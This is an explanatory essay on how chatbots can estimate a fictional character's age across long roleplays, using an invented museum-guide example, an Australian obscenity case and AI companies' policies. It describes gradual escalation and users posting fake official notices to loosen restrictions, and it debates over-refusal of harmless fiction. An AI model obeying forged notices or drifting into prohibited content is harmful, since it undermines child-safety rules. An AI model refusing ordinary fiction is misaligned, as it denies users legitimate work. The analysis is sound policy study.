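# How AI models should judge a fictional character's age as a long roleplay unfolds

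## Stated ages, later details and the limits of a chatbot's memory

In character roleplay with a chatbot, a person and a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) write a story together, each supplying the speech and actions of at least one character. The stories include school comedies, detective plots, fantasy adventures and romances, and some run to hundreds of messages. Anthropic instructs its Claude models never to write romantic or sexual content involving a minor, and its *Usage Policy* extends the ban on sexualizing minors to fiction and roleplay. To follow such rules, a model needs to estimate how old the characters are.

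A character's age is usually easy to estimate in a short story. In a long one, a user may introduce a character as an adult, but later details may gradually make her seem like a child. By then, the model may no longer have the sentence that gave her age. If it always relies on the first stated age, it could end up writing a romance for a character who is now effectively a schoolgirl. But disregarding that age at the first mention of a school would make it refuse a lot of harmless fiction. Researchers call refusing acceptable requests like these "over-refusal".

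### How a text roleplay is built

A roleplay proceeds in turns, each of which is one message from the user or one reply from the model. Before the first turn, somebody usually writes a character description, a fixed text that tells the model who its character is. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models for roleplay, gives a typical description that starts with name, age, gender, occupation and appearance, then covers personality, skills, manner of speaking, background, personal history and relationships. If a character's age is stated anywhere, the description is the natural place for it.

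Roleplay characters often have no stated age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied Character.AI, a platform where users build and share characters. Creators must fill in only a name and a greeting (the character's opening message), while the longer description and definition are optional. Among 1,468 of the most popular characters, 23% had an age somewhere in the creator's text, compared with 16% in a random sample of 1,000. The team extracted these details with a language model and checked its work by hand on 149 characters, so the percentages could be slightly off, but hardly by enough to change the conclusion that creators gave no age for most characters on the platform. Some of these characters will still have an age that fans may know from the original work, since 39% of the popular descriptions and 57% of the random ones included a character from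 an existing game, show or book.

The description reaches the model as one part of a much longer text. The system prompt usually comes before it. This is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the roleplay, and it might tell the model to write as a character, keep replies short or avoid certain topics. *AdaMARP* (2026), a research framework for roleplay with several characters, uses a fairly standard layout, in this order: the character's profile, notes on the other characters, instructions and the dialogue so far. SillyTavern is a program for running roleplays on a model of the user's choice. According to *Prompts*, part of its manual, a single request can also include a description of the user's character, facts about the story's world, summaries of past conversation and a last set of instructions after the newest message.

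The program rebuilds this whole text for every reply, adding the model's latest turn to the history. So if the model improvises a detail about its own character in turn 30, that detail is in the text it uses to write turn 32.

Descriptions and history may not carry equal weight. According to SillyTavern, a model treats the opening instructions as something from the distant past, which the message history then updates. This is a rule of thumb from people who run roleplays, not a measurement. If it holds, later events in the story can change a fact given at the top of the text, which is what most authors want. A character described as a sailor may retire to a farm, and her age can change in the same way.

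### What the model can still read

A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the company used to train the model. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once a sentence has left the window, the model cannot use it, even if the user can still scroll up and read it.

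Context windows used to be small. SillyTavern's *Character Design* gives the example of a model limited to 2,048 tokens, where a 1,000-token description takes up about half the window and leaves room for about three exchanges if each reply is 200 to 300 tokens. Most of Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, the length of several novels, so the problem is rarer, but it can still occur. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, for instance, says that Claude Sonnet 5 starts condensing a conversation at 500,000 tokens, half its nominal capacity. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text in the window grows, an effect it calls context rot. A character's age may therefore still be in the window but influence the replies less than it did at the start.

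When a conversation outgrows the space allotted to it, a service can truncate it by dropping the oldest turns, or replace earlier turns in the context window with a shortened account called a rolling summary. Anthropic describes chat interfaces that truncate on a "first in, first out" basis. A service can also have persistent memory, which consists of notes it keeps outside the conversation and supplies to the model again later.

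These methods can be used together. On paid Claude plans with the necessary feature switched on, Claude summarizes earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, and Anthropic keeps the full history so that Claude can refer back to it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes notes that carry over preferences and details from past chats, but cautions that the feature does not retain everything. On Character.AI, users can choose information that a character should always remember, according to a guide from Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site.

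Whether a stated age stays in the prompt therefore depends on where it was written. SillyTavern sends the character description with every request, so "She is 22" in the description will still be there on the thousandth turn. It sends the opening message once, at the start of the chat, and that message then becomes the oldest part of the history, so an age stated there or in the user's first message may be gone by then.

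### Stated ages, age cues and the threshold of 18

A stated age is one given outright for a character, as in "She is 22." An age cue is a detail that makes some ages more likely without stating one, such as a school year or the need for a guardian's signature. Cues vary widely in strength. A school year usually narrows the range to a year or two, while a fondness for cartoons barely narrows it.

As cues of childhood accumulate, a character may become minor-coded, meaning presented with the traits of a child, even if the stated age is 25 or no age is given. Kieserman and colleagues use the similar phrase "child-coded" and describe it as a gray zone that a platform's enforcement may not reach. Many other characters are explicitly minors. Among Character.AI descriptions that gave an age, 21% of the popular ones and 28% of the random ones included someone between 13 and 17. A fifteen-year-old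 in a story about a school orchestra is ordinary fiction, and a model has no reason to refuse it.

The line between minor and adult is usually 18. Article 1 of the United Nations *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, as published by UNICEF, defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets majority earlier. Anthropic drops the exception and counts anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". Under that definition, moving a story to a country where people come of age at 16 does not make a seventeen-year-old character an adult. A 2025 text in Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's published instructions for its chatbot, also included people over 18 whom their region defines as minors.

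### Three ages in one conversation

A roleplay has at least three people whose ages could come up: the user, who is a real person, the character the user plays, and the character the model plays. SillyTavern's *Personas* calls the user's character a persona, which can have its own written description, including an age. The cast can also be larger. Kieserman and colleagues found creators who had put a whole family or classroom into one chatbot, and a SillyTavern user can switch personas mid-chat, with earlier messages staying under the old persona's name.

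Suppose a user in an adventure story types, "Homework first, then the lighthouse." The user may be a student who is about to leave the keyboard for an hour. The user's character may be a student who can't set out until the work is done, or an aunt reminding her nephew, whom the model plays. The sentence doesn't specify whose homework it is, and only the rest of the conversation can clarify that. Homework doesn't settle anyone's age either, since universities and evening classes also assign it.

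The three readings have different consequences. If the person at the keyboard is under 18, the service may have to treat the whole account differently, whatever the story is about. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how the company moves people into a separate teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes an age check for users who show signs of being younger. A character's age, whether the user or the model plays that character, affects what the story may contain. A romance is unacceptable if any character in it is underage, so it is still unacceptable if the user's character is 15 and the model's character is 30.

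Mixing these ages up causes errors in more than one direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adult subscribers ended up in the teen version after OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction. The article suggested, without testing it, that questions on topics relevant to teenagers might be one trigger. If so, a teacher or novelist who asks about teenagers could be mistaken for one. The opposite error is to guess at the user's age to make a story look more innocent than it is. Anthropic tells Claude not to assume that the user must be a minor when content is directed at a minor.

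School settings make the confusion likely. Kieserman and colleagues found a school or other educational setting in 20% of the popular descriptions and 14% of the random ones, including scenes about homework and class projects. Some creators cast the user as a student. On Reddit, people who worried about their use of the platform wrote that it had interrupted their real classes and homework. The researchers took this combined evidence as a sign that many users were young. That inference seems reasonable for a platform as a whole, but it is much weaker for any single conversation, because adults write school stories too.

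### The story of Mara

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. The model plays Mara, a guide at a maritime museum. Her character description covers her job, her dry humor and her knowledge of ship models, but doesn't give her age. The user plays Anselm, an illustrator who has come to draw the collection, and introduces Mara as 22 in their first message. Over the next sixty turns, the characters discover that an old logbook is missing and start looking for it.

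The museum's director then plans an overnight visit to an archive up the coast. The user writes that Mara cannot go until her guardian has signed the form, and in the model's reply Mara promises to bring it back the next day. Some twenty turns later, the model has Mara say she will be late on Friday because of her tenth-grade class. In American schools, tenth-graders are usually 15 or 16. Soon afterwards the conversation reaches its allotted length, and the program replaces the first fifty turns with a summary that describes Mara as a guide at a maritime museum who is searching for a logbook with Anselm. The summary is accurate but omits the number 22, while the guardian's form and the tenth-grade class are still in the window word for word.

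The story has no romance, so the model can continue the search for the logbook whatever Mara's age. Her age would become decisive only if the plot turned toward romance. Even without romance, the story already presents three difficulties.

One possibility is that Mara's stated age contradicts the cues. A 22-year-old is not ordinarily in tenth grade, so the age and the cues cannot both describe her at the same moment, and nobody in the story has said which to discard.

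Another is gradual escalation, or movement toward prohibited content in steps that each look small. Mara's story does not move toward anything prohibited, but it does change in similarly small steps. A guardian's signature could be a quirk of the museum's insurance, and a remark about a class could pass without notice. A reader who saw only the latest message would never see two of these details together. Noticing the drift takes whole-conversation judgment, which means deciding based on everything said so far.

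Statements can also be lost. Once the summary replaces the earlier turns, a model that works only from its context window can no longer fully judge the whole conversation, because part of it is missing. The contradiction is no longer visible either, since only the later cues remain. If the summary had covered the later turns instead, "22" might have survived and the cues might have been lost. Summaries can also change a fact outright.

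None of this shows that the user set out to turn Mara into a child. The Friday scene could be a flashback to her school days, or the story may have jumped in time unannounced. The user may have confused Mara with a character from another story. The model introduced the line about the class, so the mistake may be its own. Museum guides also lead school groups, so "her tenth-grade class" might be the one she has to show the ship models to on Friday.

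## An Australian court's reading of a character described as 18

In February 2026 a Sydney magistrate, Bree Chisholm, found that the erotic novel *Daddy's Little Toy* was child abuse material because it implied that its main character, Lucy, was a child. Lauren Mastrosa, who wrote the book under the pen name Tori Woods, had stated many times that Lucy was 18. In the novel, Lucy pretends to be a toddler in her relationship with an older man.

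Mara's story has a much milder version of the same conflict, with only a couple of age cues and no romance. Lucy's childlike traits appear throughout the novel, including in its sexual scenes.

### The prosecution of Lauren Mastrosa

Mastrosa sent the novel to 21 advance readers in March 2025, according to Bolza's court report for the Australian Associated Press, *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*. Excerpts spread online and drew a backlash, and somebody complained to the crime-reporting line Crime Stoppers. Police arrested Mastrosa that month and charged her with producing, disseminating and possessing child abuse material. All three charges fall under section 91H of the New South Wales Crimes Act, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison, according to *What is the meaning of child abuse material*, a commentary on the charges by the law firm Criminal Defence Lawyers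 Australia.

At the hearing in Blacktown Local Court, Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that Lucy was an adult throughout and that the law did not stop anyone writing about adults who play such roles. Senior Constable Liam Matson, who had read the whole novel for the police, disagreed that Lucy was always 18, pointing to an early passage in which the older man recalls her as a three-year-old. But he conceded that all the sexual contact takes place when she is 18.

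If any of those scenes had been set in Lucy's childhood, the prosecutor could have relied on her age in the story, which would have been the simplest way to seek a conviction. After this concession, he had to show that the book implied a child while calling her an adult. He argued that the references to 18 elsewhere did not change what certain chapters described, and that a person who tore those chapters out and read them alone would be reading child abuse material.

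Chisholm found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges on 10 February 2026. On 28 April she sentenced Mastrosa to an 18-month community corrections order, served outside prison, and placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. Bolza reported in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book* that Cunneen had argued Mastrosa set out to write an erotic book and made a mistake. Chisholm accepted that Mastrosa had seemed shocked by her arrest and had cooperated with the police, but gave more weight to the months Mastrosa had spent writing and to the need to deter others.

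Mastrosa appealed against both the conviction and the sentence, and the case was due before Parramatta District Court in June 2026, according to Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*. This section relies on reporters' February accounts of Chisholm's reasoning, which an appeal court could replace. The Local Court is the lowest court in the state's system and its findings do not bind other courts, so even if Chisholm's reasoning stands, another magistrate could read a similar novel differently.

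### Why the number 18 did not settle the matter

The answer lies mostly in one phrase of the state's definition. Under section 91FB of the *Crimes Act 1900*, as published online by AustLII, child abuse material concerns a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child". A prosecutor needs to prove only one of these three alternatives. A stated age is strong evidence of what a character "is" but weaker evidence of what a text implies, because a writer can call a character an adult and then describe a child.

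A real woman of 30 who looks 15 is still 30, and her birth certificate can prove it. Lucy exists only in the novel, and nothing outside it can settle her age. The same author wrote the sentence that makes her 18 and the sentences that make her seem like a toddler, so a reader has to work out her age from all of them together.

Parliament added this wording through the *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Act 2010 No 9* (NSW Legislation, 2010). The federal Criminal Code (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) treats pictures and words separately. A picture counts if the person in it "appears to be" under 18, while a written description counts if the person "is, or is implied to be, under 18 years of age". The difference makes sense because a reader can judge the age of a character in a novel only from what the words suggest.

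State and federal law also define a child differently. The age limit for the New South Wales offense has been 16 since 2009, according to NSW Public Defenders' *Statutory Provisions for Child Pornography / Child Abuse Offences*. Victoria has a similar definition but sets the limit at 18, according to Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Child sexual abuse material charges*. On the state charges, Chisholm therefore had to decide whether the book implied someone under 16. The difference in age limits had no practical effect for a character written as a toddler, but it could decide a case about one who seems to be 16 or 17. Anthropic's rule for Claude avoids the problem by using 18 everywhere.

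A conviction requires more than an implied age. The material must also show or describe abuse, sexual activity or certain parts of the body, in a way that reasonable persons would find offensive in all the circumstances. To judge offensiveness, a court considers the standards of reasonable adults, any literary, artistic or educational merit, and the general character of the work. Mara's logbook story would fall well outside the definition even if everyone agreed that she was 15. A serious novel about a child who survives abuse could be defended on its literary merit.

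1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Chisholm applied the test. She read all 210 pages and found that the book implied Lucy was a child, despite its repeated references to her being 18. She cited the way Lucy spoke and behaved, the toys she played with, the physical care she needed and what the older man called her. The court also heard that the cover was pastel pink, with the title in children's alphabet blocks.

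Chisholm thought it particularly important that the childlike descriptions were in the sexual passages themselves. The language came back "again and again", and in her view this left the reader picturing a young child in those scenes. The press accounts do not give her full reasoning, so it is hard to say whether a few scattered details would have been enough. But she clearly judged the book by what it described at the points that mattered legally, rather than by counting statements of age against childlike details.

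The best argument on the other side is that Lucy was only pretending. Cunneen argued this forcefully, three times citing a man dressed as a baby on a Mardi Gras float, whom nobody would mistake for one. The comparison is less apt for a novel, because spectators can see the grown man the whole time, while a reader sees only what the author describes. If page after page describes a small child, the reader may stop picturing an adult.

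A character can pretend to be a child without making her real age unclear. Suppose Mara, who is 22, dresses up as a twelve-year-old cabin boy for the museum's open day, complains that the hat itches and then goes back to cataloguing ship models. The costume isn't evidence that she is twelve, because the story keeps showing the adult wearing it. Chisholm's finding gives a model no reason to treat her as a child.

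### Cartoons, books and chatroom messages

Australian courts had already decided that a fictional character can be a "person" for these purposes. The New South Wales Supreme Court decided the leading case, *McEwen v Simmons*, in 2008. Alan McEwen appealed his conviction over sexual cartoons of figures modeled on the children in *The Simpsons*, arguing that they plainly departed from the human form. Justice Michael Adams held that an unrealistic drawing could still depict a person, according to Chortle's *Simpsons cartoon 'is child porn'* (2008). McEwen's punishment, a fine of 3,000 Australian dollars and a two-year good behavior bond for each offense, therefore stood, according to the Irish Examiner's *Simpsons-style cartoon is child porn*.

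The dispute in *McEwen* was about whether cartoons count as people, so the case offers little help with a character whose age is in doubt. It does rule out the argument, in Mastrosa's case, that Lucy cannot be a child because she does not exist.

Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia describes two cases about writing. In *Traynor v McCullough* (2011), the Supreme Court of Tasmania upheld a man's conviction for possessing a book of fictional stories about children. *R v Jarrold* (2010), from New South Wales, is closer to roleplay because it involved descriptions that a man had typed in an online chatroom. The court treated their origin in fantasy as irrelevant. Nothing in either account suggests that the characters had a stated adult age, so Mastrosa's conviction goes further than both.

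*Jarrold* also matters because a roleplay with a chatbot is a written conversation, not a published book. The federal definition of "material" covers anything in any form that can constitute a communication, which is broad enough to include a chat log. None of these cases raised the question of how a court would divide responsibility between a user, a company and a model that wrote half the lines. Broad definitions also limit how researchers can test models, though New South Wales has a defense for research approved by its attorney general.

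### Written fiction in three other countries

In the United States, the Supreme Court rejected wording close to Australia's in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It struck down a 1996 federal ban on images that appeared to be of a minor, partly because the ban could have covered serious films in which adults play teenagers. Congress replied in 2003 with a narrower offense, section 1466A of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers visual depictions, including drawings and cartoons. Text alone falls under general obscenity law, which protects a work if, taken as a whole, it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors could still bring a case over a novel like Mastrosa's, but they would have to prove that it was obscene, and Lucy's implied age would be only part of their argument.

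Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers text that advocates sexual activity with a person under 18, and text whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the person could be imaginary, but it exempted work that people write alone and keep for themselves. The provision on pictures extends to anyone depicted as being under 18. The provisions on text lack that phrase, so a Canadian author whose character is stated to be 18 might have an argument that Mastrosa did not. A legitimate artistic purpose can also be a defense. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the horror novelist Yvan Godbout, who had been charged over a passage about child abuse, and held parts of the rules on written material unconstitutional.

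In England and Wales, the test most like Australia's applies only to images. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offense to possess certain sexual images of children, even drawn ones. A figure counts as a child if the predominant impression is of a child, even if some physical features are adult. Chisholm applied much the same reasoning to prose. English law deals with prose mainly through the Obscene Publications Act 1959, under which a work is obscene if it tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. That Act is aimed at publishers, not people who merely own a book, and it has a public-good defense that covers literature.

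The same novel could therefore be a crime in Sydney because of the age it implies for a character, while a court in London or New York would focus mostly on other questions. National law doesn't give a chatbot company with users in all these places a single standard for fictional ages, so the company has to write its own. That standard can be stricter than any of these statutes, for example by banning minor-coded characters from romance whatever their stated age.

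### Free expression and vagueness

One could object that the conviction punishes someone for a book that harmed no child. Cunneen told the court that the novel depicted no real child, and at sentencing she added that its characters were fictional and the copies had been destroyed. Laws against photographs and films of abuse protect the children in them. A novel has no such victim, so banning it needs a different justification.

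Adams's one answer in *McEwen* was that fictional material could "fuel demand" for material made by abusing real children. Milijana Masanovic, the prosecutor at Mastrosa's sentencing, similarly said that the novel normalized child abuse material and fed the market for exploitation. Neither a judge's view that fiction could have this effect nor a prosecutor's assertion that it did is much evidence for the causal claim. The US Supreme Court considered a comparable argument in *Ashcroft* and found the link too indirect to justify a ban on images made without real children.

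The Australian definition, however, depends on what reasonable adults would find offensive, not on that link, and Chisholm thought the novel far exceeded that standard. The four countries disagree about whether offensiveness is a good enough reason to convict a novelist, which is a question about the limits of criminal law. A company's decision about what its own chatbot will write is much easier to defend, because if Claude declines to write a scene, the user is still free to write it and no one is put on a register.

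The vagueness objection is more useful here, because a model faces the same difficulty. Matson testified that police received no formal training in classifying this material, and Cunneen argued that officers could therefore apply their own interpretations. She also suggested that officers who had already arrested and searched someone would find it hard to admit to a reasonable doubt. Mastrosa told police that she did not want the book out if it was "incriminating unintentionally", which suggests that she had not foreseen the problem.

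There are decent replies to this objection. An officer's reading only starts a case, and here a magistrate read the whole novel before deciding. The statute also lists matters that a court must consider, including literary merit. But most of that list concerns whether a work is offensive, and it gives no guidance on how many childlike details imply a child or how much a stated age counts against them. The lack of guidance mattered little in Mastrosa's case, because so many details pointed clearly to a toddler. It would matter much more for a character who lives with her parents, giggles and has a curfew, since plenty of adults do all three.

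So the finding is good evidence that a character may not count as an adult even if the text repeatedly states an adult age, but it is little help in judging a mixed case like Mara's.

### A finished novel and an unfinished story

Chisholm judged a finished book, so she could read to the end before deciding what the first page meant, and turn back to check a phrase and see how often it recurred. A model playing Mara has to decide what to write on turn 86 without knowing what turn 90 will contain, which could include an innocent explanation for the tenth-grade class.

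On the other hand, a court must judge a novel as written, while the model can ask the user whether Mara is the student or the guide, or continue the search for the logbook until the story makes it clear. The model is also one of the story's authors, so it may have introduced the implication it is judging, as with Mara's class.

The standard of proof also differs. A criminal court convicts only if it has no reasonable doubt, because a mistake can put an innocent person in prison. If a model wrongly refuses to write a romance, the user loses only a scene. So even if a court would acquit an author because Lucy's age was in doubt, that wouldn't mean a model should write the scene, because the same doubt leaves a real chance that the character is a child.

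Truncating a roleplay is much like tearing out the chapters in the prosecutor's example. Once the program has dropped Mara's early turns, the model has only the later ones. If a romance began there, those turns would describe a romance with a schoolgirl, and on the prosecutor's argument, an age stated in the missing part would not change that. But missing turns can also make an adult look like a child. If the program dropped the turn in which Mara put on her costume for the open day, a model reading the rest could mistake an adult museum guide for a twelve-year-old cabin boy.

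## What AI companies' rules say about the ages of fictional characters

Anthropic, OpenAI and JanitorAI, a site where adults create roleplay characters and chat with them, all prohibit sexual content about minors in fiction. JanitorAI's rules are the most explicit about a character like Mara, whose stated age conflicts with later details. They treat her as a minor. Anthropic gives Claude no test for determining a fictional character's age.

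The documents are written for different readers. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what users and developers may do with Claude. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The system prompt gives instructions to the model in Anthropic's own apps. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes, at much greater length, the values Anthropic tries to train into the model.

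All of these texts set out how companies intend their models to behave. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as they intend, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe its Model Spec as an outline of "intended model behavior". Written instructions do have some effect, since Anthropic found that its system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. But nobody can tell from the rules what a model would write for Mara on turn 86.

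### Fiction, romance and explicit scenes

Anthropic's ban on sexualizing minors in fiction applies to every product that developers build on Claude, according to the company's *Child safety guidance for developers*. Even the developer of a small roleplay app can't opt out, and must also add their own safeguards.

The Usage Policy also bans erotic chats and other sexually explicit content for everyone, so Claude should decline an explicit scene even if Mara is 22. Her age still matters for milder material, because Anthropic's system prompt of 9 November, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), also rules out romance involving minors.

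Taken literally, the ban on romance covers much ordinary literature. Juliet is thirteen in Shakespeare's play, and many coming-of-age novels include a crush between classmates. A New South Wales court would consider a work's literary merit, but the prompt makes no exception for it.

OpenAI also prohibits stories that put minors in sexual situations, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Its list of prohibited uses includes "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", where "underaged" could describe either the user or the character. If it describes the character, the rule bans a scene in which a twelve-year-old has a sword fight. Most of the neighboring items concern harm to young users, so OpenAI probably did not mean to ban such scenes.

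*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the February 2025 Model Spec as wholly prohibiting only one category, sexual content involving minors. The model could not translate or otherwise transform such text even if the user supplied it, though it could do so with other restricted material. OpenAI lists no change to this ban among its revisions from September 2025 to August 2026.

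OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, which it added to the Model Spec in December 2025, apply to users aged 13 to 17, regardless of the characters' ages. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that when the company is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the teen experience and lets adults verify their age. A fictional character such as Mara can't verify her age because she has no identification to show.

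JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content* prohibits characters under 18 even in wholesome stories, and a user who plays one permanently loses their account. It allows children only in the background, such as a daughter mentioned in one sentence of the description.

### When a stated adult age is not enough

JanitorAI tells creators that calling a character 18 or older does not by itself make the character acceptable. Its test is whether the character gives the overall impression of a minor when the stated age is ignored, which is close to how the Sydney magistrate read Lucy. JanitorAI lists details that count against an adult age, including references to guardianship and the compulsory schooling typical of minors, both of which apply to Mara. It also treats a character with no specified age as underage, so Mara's description alone would break its rules.

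JanitorAI requires the creator to write the age in the character's personality or scenario field, because its system does not reliably retain the title, the tags or the opening message. Most Character.AI characters have no age in the creator's text, so the same rule there would force most creators to edit their work. But the edit is only one sentence long, and it would have kept Mara's "22" from disappearing with the early turns.

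Stating an adult age is also not enough for a character who is a minor in an existing book or show. JanitorAI lets creators age up such a character only if they also give the character a convincing adult life, with a matching history and surroundings, and it doesn't let anyone age up a real child.

These rules can wrongly flag adult characters because some details that suggest childhood, such as having a legal guardian, also occur in adult life. JanitorAI permits adult characters to pretend to be younger if they keep their adult judgment throughout, which would allow Mara's cabin-boy costume. It bans characters whose minds revert to childhood, but it counts any character without "full adult cognition" as minor-coded, which would include a seventy-year-old with dementia. JanitorAI surely didn't intend this, but a model that applied the wording strictly would treat that character as a minor.

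Neither Anthropic's Usage Policy nor its system prompt explains how much weight to give a character's stated adult age. Anthropic does use an overall-impression test for copyright. In an example from *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026), a user asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude is supposed to recognize Sonic and decline to draw him, because a description can identify a character as clearly as a name can. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the same request produced almost exactly Anthropic's example reply.

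One could apply the same reasoning to age and conclude that a character who attends tenth grade is a schoolgirl, whatever age the text gives. The parallel is only partial, because Mara's details fit many people, including some adults, whereas the hedgehog's description fits one famous character.

### Filling the gaps in a story

Two instructions in Claude's prompt come closer to Mara's problem. One forbids Claude to add unstated assumptions that make a request seem safer than it was as written, for example by interpreting amorous language as platonic. Anthropic wrote it for content directed at a minor, such as a letter to a child.

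The instruction doesn't strictly apply to the museum story, because nobody in it is writing to a child and it is unclear whether Mara is one. If it did apply, it would stop the model from writing a romance by assuming that Mara only leads the tenth-grade class, because the model would be inventing that fact as an excuse.

But extending the instruction to every character would be a mistake. All fiction leaves details out, and if a model could never assume that a barista is an adult, it would have to ask the age of everyone in a love story. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should help by default and decline only when there is a concrete risk of serious harm, which is a good reason not to question the barista's age. For fictional characters, the ban on assumptions makes more sense once the story contains some sign that a character may be a child.

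The other instruction is that if Claude notices itself mentally recasting a request to make it appropriate, it should take this as a signal to refuse. The idea seems to be that an acceptable request doesn't need recasting. A capable model can think up an innocent version of almost anything, so finding one is weak evidence that the request is acceptable. If the model decides, in order to write the romance, that the guardian's form must be for insurance and the class must be one that Mara teaches, it is doing what Anthropic warns about.

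Honest interpretation also involves considering innocent explanations. While the first turn is still in the context window, the model can use Mara's stated age of 22 as evidence that she probably leads the class. Once the summary has dropped her age, the model can only guess that somebody introduced her as an adult. The guess happens to be right, but the model can't distinguish it from reframing, and under the instruction, that counts against the guess.

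The model can avoid guessing by asking the user, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to request clarification when something is truly ambiguous.

### One message or the whole conversation

The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to judge a conversation as a whole when the subject is weapons. Claude must consider everything it has produced and stop if it adds up to a weapons design or an attack plan, even if each step seemed small. Claude must not treat a summary showing that it helped in an earlier session as permission to continue. The child-safety rules in the same prompt contain no such instruction, and the September prompt for Fable 5.1 lacks it even for weapons.

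Part of the reasoning also applies to age, because a model that judged each message separately could miss the pattern in the details about Mara, just as it could miss a weapon that a user requested one component at a time.

But a later message can change what a detail about age implies, whereas it can't take back technical help, such as an explanation of how to make a component. If the story reveals on turn 90 that Mara leads the tenth-grade class, the earlier remark is no longer evidence that she is a child. When Claude judges a character's age from the whole conversation, it therefore has to be able to resolve doubts as well as raise them. The details are also harmless in themselves, since mentioning a school year in a story about a logbook contributes to nothing prohibited.

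The warning about summaries applies here too. Suppose a summary records that Mara and Anselm have been courting for twenty turns. The model that wrote those turns may have missed cues about Mara's age, so its willingness to write them doesn't make it acceptable to continue. That willingness is still weak evidence that she is an adult, because the model may still have been able to see her stated age. A summary that records "Mara, 22" is much better evidence, because it preserves a fact about the story rather than a past decision.

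In long chats, Anthropic can also add a text called the long_conversation_reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the reminder contains facts about the story. It might remind Claude not to write romance involving minors, but Claude would still need to work out whether Mara is a minor. Users can also type text that looks like an official notice, so Anthropic tells Claude in the prompt to be cautious about such text and says it never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. A notice declaring every character an adult would therefore be just a statement by the user.

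Anthropic publishes only the core prompt, so it could well have rules on summaries or memory that the public hasn't read. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, its answers described further blocks of the prompt, including notes on its memory system, though a model's description of its own instructions can be wrong.

OpenAI checks individual prompts and also uses what it calls context-aware classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Human experts review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of a conversation the classifiers process. Its *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends that outside developers use a moderation tool that has a category for sexual content involving minors. Such a tool can assess only the text a developer sends it, and if the developer sends just the latest message, that text won't include Mara's stated age or her tenth-grade class.

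JanitorAI's rules mostly cover what creators write before a chat begins. They require every part of a character to present an adult consistently, but they give no guidance on how to treat an adult character who starts to seem like a child sixty turns into a chat.

### After a refusal

Once Claude refuses a request for child-safety reasons, its prompt requires "extreme caution" with all the user's later requests in that conversation. Willison singled out this rule in April 2026, when Anthropic greatly expanded the child-safety section for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude can still respond to requests such as finding a logbook, but it must refuse any that someone could use to groom or harm a child.

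The rule is useful against a user who keeps rewording a request until the model gives in, but it is harder on an honest user. Suppose the user proposes a romance on turn 90, the model declines because of the tenth-grade class, and the user answers that Mara is 22, as the first message said. This is true, but someone trying to persuade the model could give the same answer, and the model can't check because the summary omits her age. Because it has already refused, the model has to be suspicious of an answer it could otherwise have treated as an ordinary clarification. This is a fairly strong argument for asking about an unclear age before refusing.

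A wrong refusal may affect more than one scene, because Claude stays cautious for the rest of the conversation. That caution, which also protects against real violations, can be lost if the program truncates the conversation and drops the refusal that prompted it.

The Fable 5.1 prompt also tells Claude that when it declines for child-safety reasons, it should state the principle without revealing which details raised its concern, because the explanation could teach someone how to reword the request. The drawback is that writers who made a mistake learn that Claude won't write the scene, but not that a single line about a class caused the refusal. The later Opus 5 prompt doesn't include this instruction.

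In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", which it expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. In Mara's case, a model could leave out the romance and carry on with the search.

The companies can also act against users' accounts. Anthropic may warn, limit or suspend users, though under its policy a blocked reply doesn't by itself show a violation. OpenAI bans and reports anyone who tries to generate child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 it added warnings and temporary pauses in access to interrupt harmful behavior, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. JanitorAI permanently closes the accounts of people who combine minor-coded characters with romance. Misjudging a character's age matters more when the penalty is heavier, since losing an account over one ambiguous line would be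 unfair, while losing a scene to an over-cautious model is only annoying.

### Three kinds of rule applied to Mara

A company could judge a character's age by the stated age, judge it by the overall portrayal, or ban child characters altogether. JanitorAI combines the last two. The table shows how each rule would work on its own once the guardian's form and the tenth-grade class have appeared.

| Rule | The search for the logbook | A romance between Mara and Anselm | A fifteen-year-old in a school orchestra |
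|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Continues | Goes ahead while "22" is available; no clear answer afterwards | Acceptable without romance |
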